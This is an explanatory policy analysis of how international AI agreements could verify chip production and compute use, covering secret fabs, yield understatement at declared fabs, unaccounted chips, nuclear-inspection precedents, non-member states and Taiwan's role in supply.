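A secret fab would leave many signs. The table lists the main ones and how a government might try to hide them.

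| Sign | What investigators would look for | How a government might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images of a large new building and its power lines | Build inside or beneath an existing industrial site |
| Electricity | A large load that stays constant day and night | Generate power on site |
| Purchases | Orders for tools and materials, and payments to suppliers | Use middlemen, or make the tools at home |
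| Staff | Chip specialists who leave their jobs for unknown employers | Give recruits false names, or train new graduates |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from builders, engineers and suppliers | Tell each worker very little, and punish leaks |
| Inspection | Chipmaking machines, cleanrooms and stocks of wafers | Refuse access on the grounds that the site is military |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of most of these methods. It gives a "high" rating to satellite images, human sources, financial intelligence, tracking of specialists and inspections of fabs, all of which could be ready within a year. Tracking materials and components gets a "medium" rating and would take one to three years, partly because many of the materials may have too many other uses. The paper concludes that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult",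 and that whistleblower programmes and international rules may be enough to expose one.

In these ratings, "high" means that there is no major technical obstacle to setting up the method, not that it is likely to catch a cheat. The ratings also assume that governments want to control AI as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even under that assumption, the paper expresses low confidence in most of the ratings and describes them as quick, preliminary estimates.

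Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion with more confidence. They consider secret fabs for leading AI chips infeasible today because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. But they tested this conclusion much less thoroughly than those about hidden data centres, for which they examined the evidence for each method and site size.

Purchases are probably the best sign of a secret fab. A fab needs at least one of almost every kind of machine, even if it makes very few chips, and only ASML sells EUV machines. A government could avoid these purchases by making its own tools, but then it would have to hide the toolmaking as well as the fab. Electricity use is a weaker sign. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants among the factories that draw constant power, so a utility might notice a heavy user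 without knowing what it makes.

China's prototype EUV machine, which stayed out of the news for months, is the closest thing to a real test. Semafor quotes one China watcher who called the use of former ASML engineers a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. Intelligence agencies may have known about it before the public did. The case suggests a government can hide a laboratory with one machine for a while, even from people looking for such projects. A production line would be harder to hide because it needs many machines, regular deliveries and far more people.

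Secret fabs could become practical as better methods reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, because fewer, simpler chips would then be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become a serious problem first, since they are smaller than fabs. AI might also find new ways to make chips. Barnett thinks a method that doesn't need huge fabs is unlikely soon, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

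### Cheating at a declared fab

A country that already makes advanced chips could keep some back, which would be much easier than building a secret fab. In the earlier Ascend 950 example, each wafer provides about as much computing power as 10 H100s, so a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take the chips from about 4,300 wafers. SMIC could process that many in about two days at the capacity SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, MIRI's limit, would take 43 wafers, or about half an hour of that capacity.

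A fab could hide chips by understating its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a fab processes 240,000 wafers a year and 35% of the dies work, as in the same example. If its managers told inspectors that only 30% worked, they could hide about 1.7 million good dies a year. After packaging, those would provide as much computing power as about 340,000 H100s.

Inspectors could prevent this by counting every die, whether or not it works. The MIRI draft treats finished chips similarly, counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Records of memory deliveries could also expose the hidden chips, which in this example would need about 2.7 million memory stacks, at four per chip. But inspectors would have to be in the memory factories too, and a country with its own memory industry might cheat in both places.

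Optimism about tracking new chips depends on who does the tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten assume the tracking system works as designed and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If Chinese officials alone monitored SMIC, or American officials alone monitored Intel, the other side would have little reason to trust the count.

### The chips that nobody can place

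The chips already in the world are a more immediate problem than a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many could be in hidden data centres:

| Step | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Total produced | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Remainder | 4.5 million |
| Part of the remainder attributed to China | 1.1 million |
| Part attributed to other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.4 million |
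| Unaccounted for after further tracing | About 1 million |

The subtraction gives 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten then judge that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is useful mainly for ruling out extreme claims. It makes a secret data centre with five million of these chips unlikely, but it isn't evidence that a cluster of a million exists, because the missing chips probably have many owners, most with nothing to hide.

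The bound is also much too high to reassure anyone who wants to enforce a strict limit. If each missing chip were as powerful as an H100, a million of them could carry out 23 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bound is not a firm maximum either, because a chip can be missing even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold the chips for only about 15% of the total. Megaspeed was a known owner, yet Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors.

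The count also can't detect secret production. The original 20.2 million would not include a hidden fab's chips, so the number unaccounted for would stay the same however many the fab made.

To find hidden chips, investigators would have to look for the data centres that use them. Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s. That many chips need about 10 megawatts of power and distinctive cooling equipment. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

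Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. Their plan is to find clusters of more than 1,000 H100s within 10 days, and clusters of more than 100 within 100 days, using sales records, interviews and local police as well as satellites. These methods should work well if a company is hiding chips from its government, but much less well if the government is hiding them. A delay could be serious, because 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in little more than a day.

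A government might try to avoid AI chips by linking ordinary phones and computers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, *AI 2040* estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many secretly, although the share would fall if people bought far more devices or training needed less compute.

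### What nuclear inspection can teach

Nuclear treaties use many of the same methods. Most countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their declarations with measurements, cameras and visits. To look for undeclared sites, the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest of these inspection systems. That record is encouraging, but it rests on only a few known attempts to cheat, and a successful one might have gone undetected. An earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

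Inspectors who visit only declared fabs and data centres will miss the most serious cheating. The MIRI draft therefore allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites at short notice. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the coalition's council approves these by unanimous consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion, and each country would still have its spies and satellites, but this would be weaker evidence than a visit.

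Some political experience from nuclear arms control also applies to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so asking governments to disclose data centres is not absurd. They also accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. Baker recommends starting with a similarly limited system for AI and expanding it later. He expects that, with the right preparation, inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. However, governments have so far treated AI as a less urgent danger than nuclear weapons, so they may be less willing to accept intrusive checks.

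Training runs and AI chips are physically harder to detect than nuclear tests and missiles. A nuclear test sends out sound waves and particles that a network of about 300 sensor stations can detect, but a training run produces nothing similar. AI chips also look much like other computer parts. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories and sometimes X-ray them. A missile needs a large vehicle, but a worker could carry dozens of bare dies in a pocket.

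The countries that evaded the early nuclear inspections needed years to build a weapon. Before finishing, they either gave up or had their programmes discovered by other governments. A secret fab would also take years to build, which would give investigators a similar chance to find it, but a hidden stock of finished chips would not give them that time.

### A country that refuses to join

A country that stays outside the agreement does not need to hide its fabs. Satellites and trade data would show what it was doing, and the members would have to decide how to respond. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it, all have nuclear weapons.

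The MIRI draft would normally bar members from selling non-members AI chips, the machines to make them, or other advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a milder condition, letting a country import advanced chips once an international agency has certified its rules for AI developers. Both plans use access to chips as a reward for joining.

If a country still tried to develop superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze its assets and deny visas to its citizens. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. The attackers would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the forbidden work stopped.

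The threat of losing supply would probably be enough to keep most countries within the limit. A small state starting from nothing would need many years to make its own lithography machines, which leaves plenty of time for negotiation and sanctions. China is the difficult case because it already has fabs, toolmakers and nuclear weapons. If it refused to join, a chip embargo would slow it but could not stop it, and an attack on its fabs could start a war.

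Barnett worries that leaders may be unwilling to use force, which would make the threat less credible. He answers that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules abroad. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt this, because several governments greatly feared a North Korean bomb but did not go to war to prevent one.

A member could also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the coalition could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A powerful country might refuse to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips could make such a breakout quick. Dismantling the chips and the supply chain could extend the time a breakout takes to a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already use.

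### Keeping supply concentrated on purpose

Barnett recommends that governments keep chip supply concentrated, because inspectors can watch a few fabs more easily than many. Governments would use export controls to stop chipmaking tools from spreading to more countries. At a minimum, they would allow the tools only into countries likely to accept inspections later.

The most obvious objection is fairness. Under the MIRI draft, sales of chipmaking machines need approval from both the United States and China, even when the buyer is a member. India or Brazil could therefore follow every rule and still be unable to build an advanced chip industry. The main nuclear treaty similarly allows five countries to keep their weapons and forbids the rest from acquiring any. Baker found that negotiators of nuclear inspections faced pressure to protect their countries' industries and sovereignty, and a permanent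 ban on chipmaking would create much more of that pressure.

Supporters can reply that members could still buy chips or rent computing power. That helps a country that wants to use AI, but not one that fears being cut off in a future dispute. Washington has changed its policy on the H20 chip more than once, which gives such countries good reason to worry. A treaty could reduce that fear by guaranteeing supply to every member that passes inspection and giving more countries a vote on sales of chipmaking tools.

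A treaty that kept out new competitors would also let ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers charge more and give them less reason to improve. But inspectors need a small number of sites, not a small number of owners. Six companies with two monitored fabs each would be about as easy to watch as one company with twelve. Governments could therefore allow new companies in countries that accept inspections, while still refusing to sell tools to countries that don't.

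**Dependence on Taiwan** may be the greatest practical risk. An earthquake, blockade or war could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. This would not directly break a limit on training, since fewer new chips would be made. But governments would rush to build fabs elsewhere, and if the United States and China were at war, they could hardly inspect each other's fabs.

Taiwan's legal position also makes inspection awkward, because Beijing claims the island as part of China. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's acceptance of IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, even though it is not a party to the main nuclear treaty. A similar arrangement could work for TSMC's fabs, although Taiwan might not welcome a system in which Beijing helps decide which machines TSMC can buy.

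Some chip production could move outside Taiwan and still be easy to monitor. Inspectors could watch TSMC's fabs in Arizona the same way as its fabs in Taiwan. A few more monitored fabs outside Taiwan would add little to the inspectors' work and would make the agreement less likely to collapse after a single disaster.
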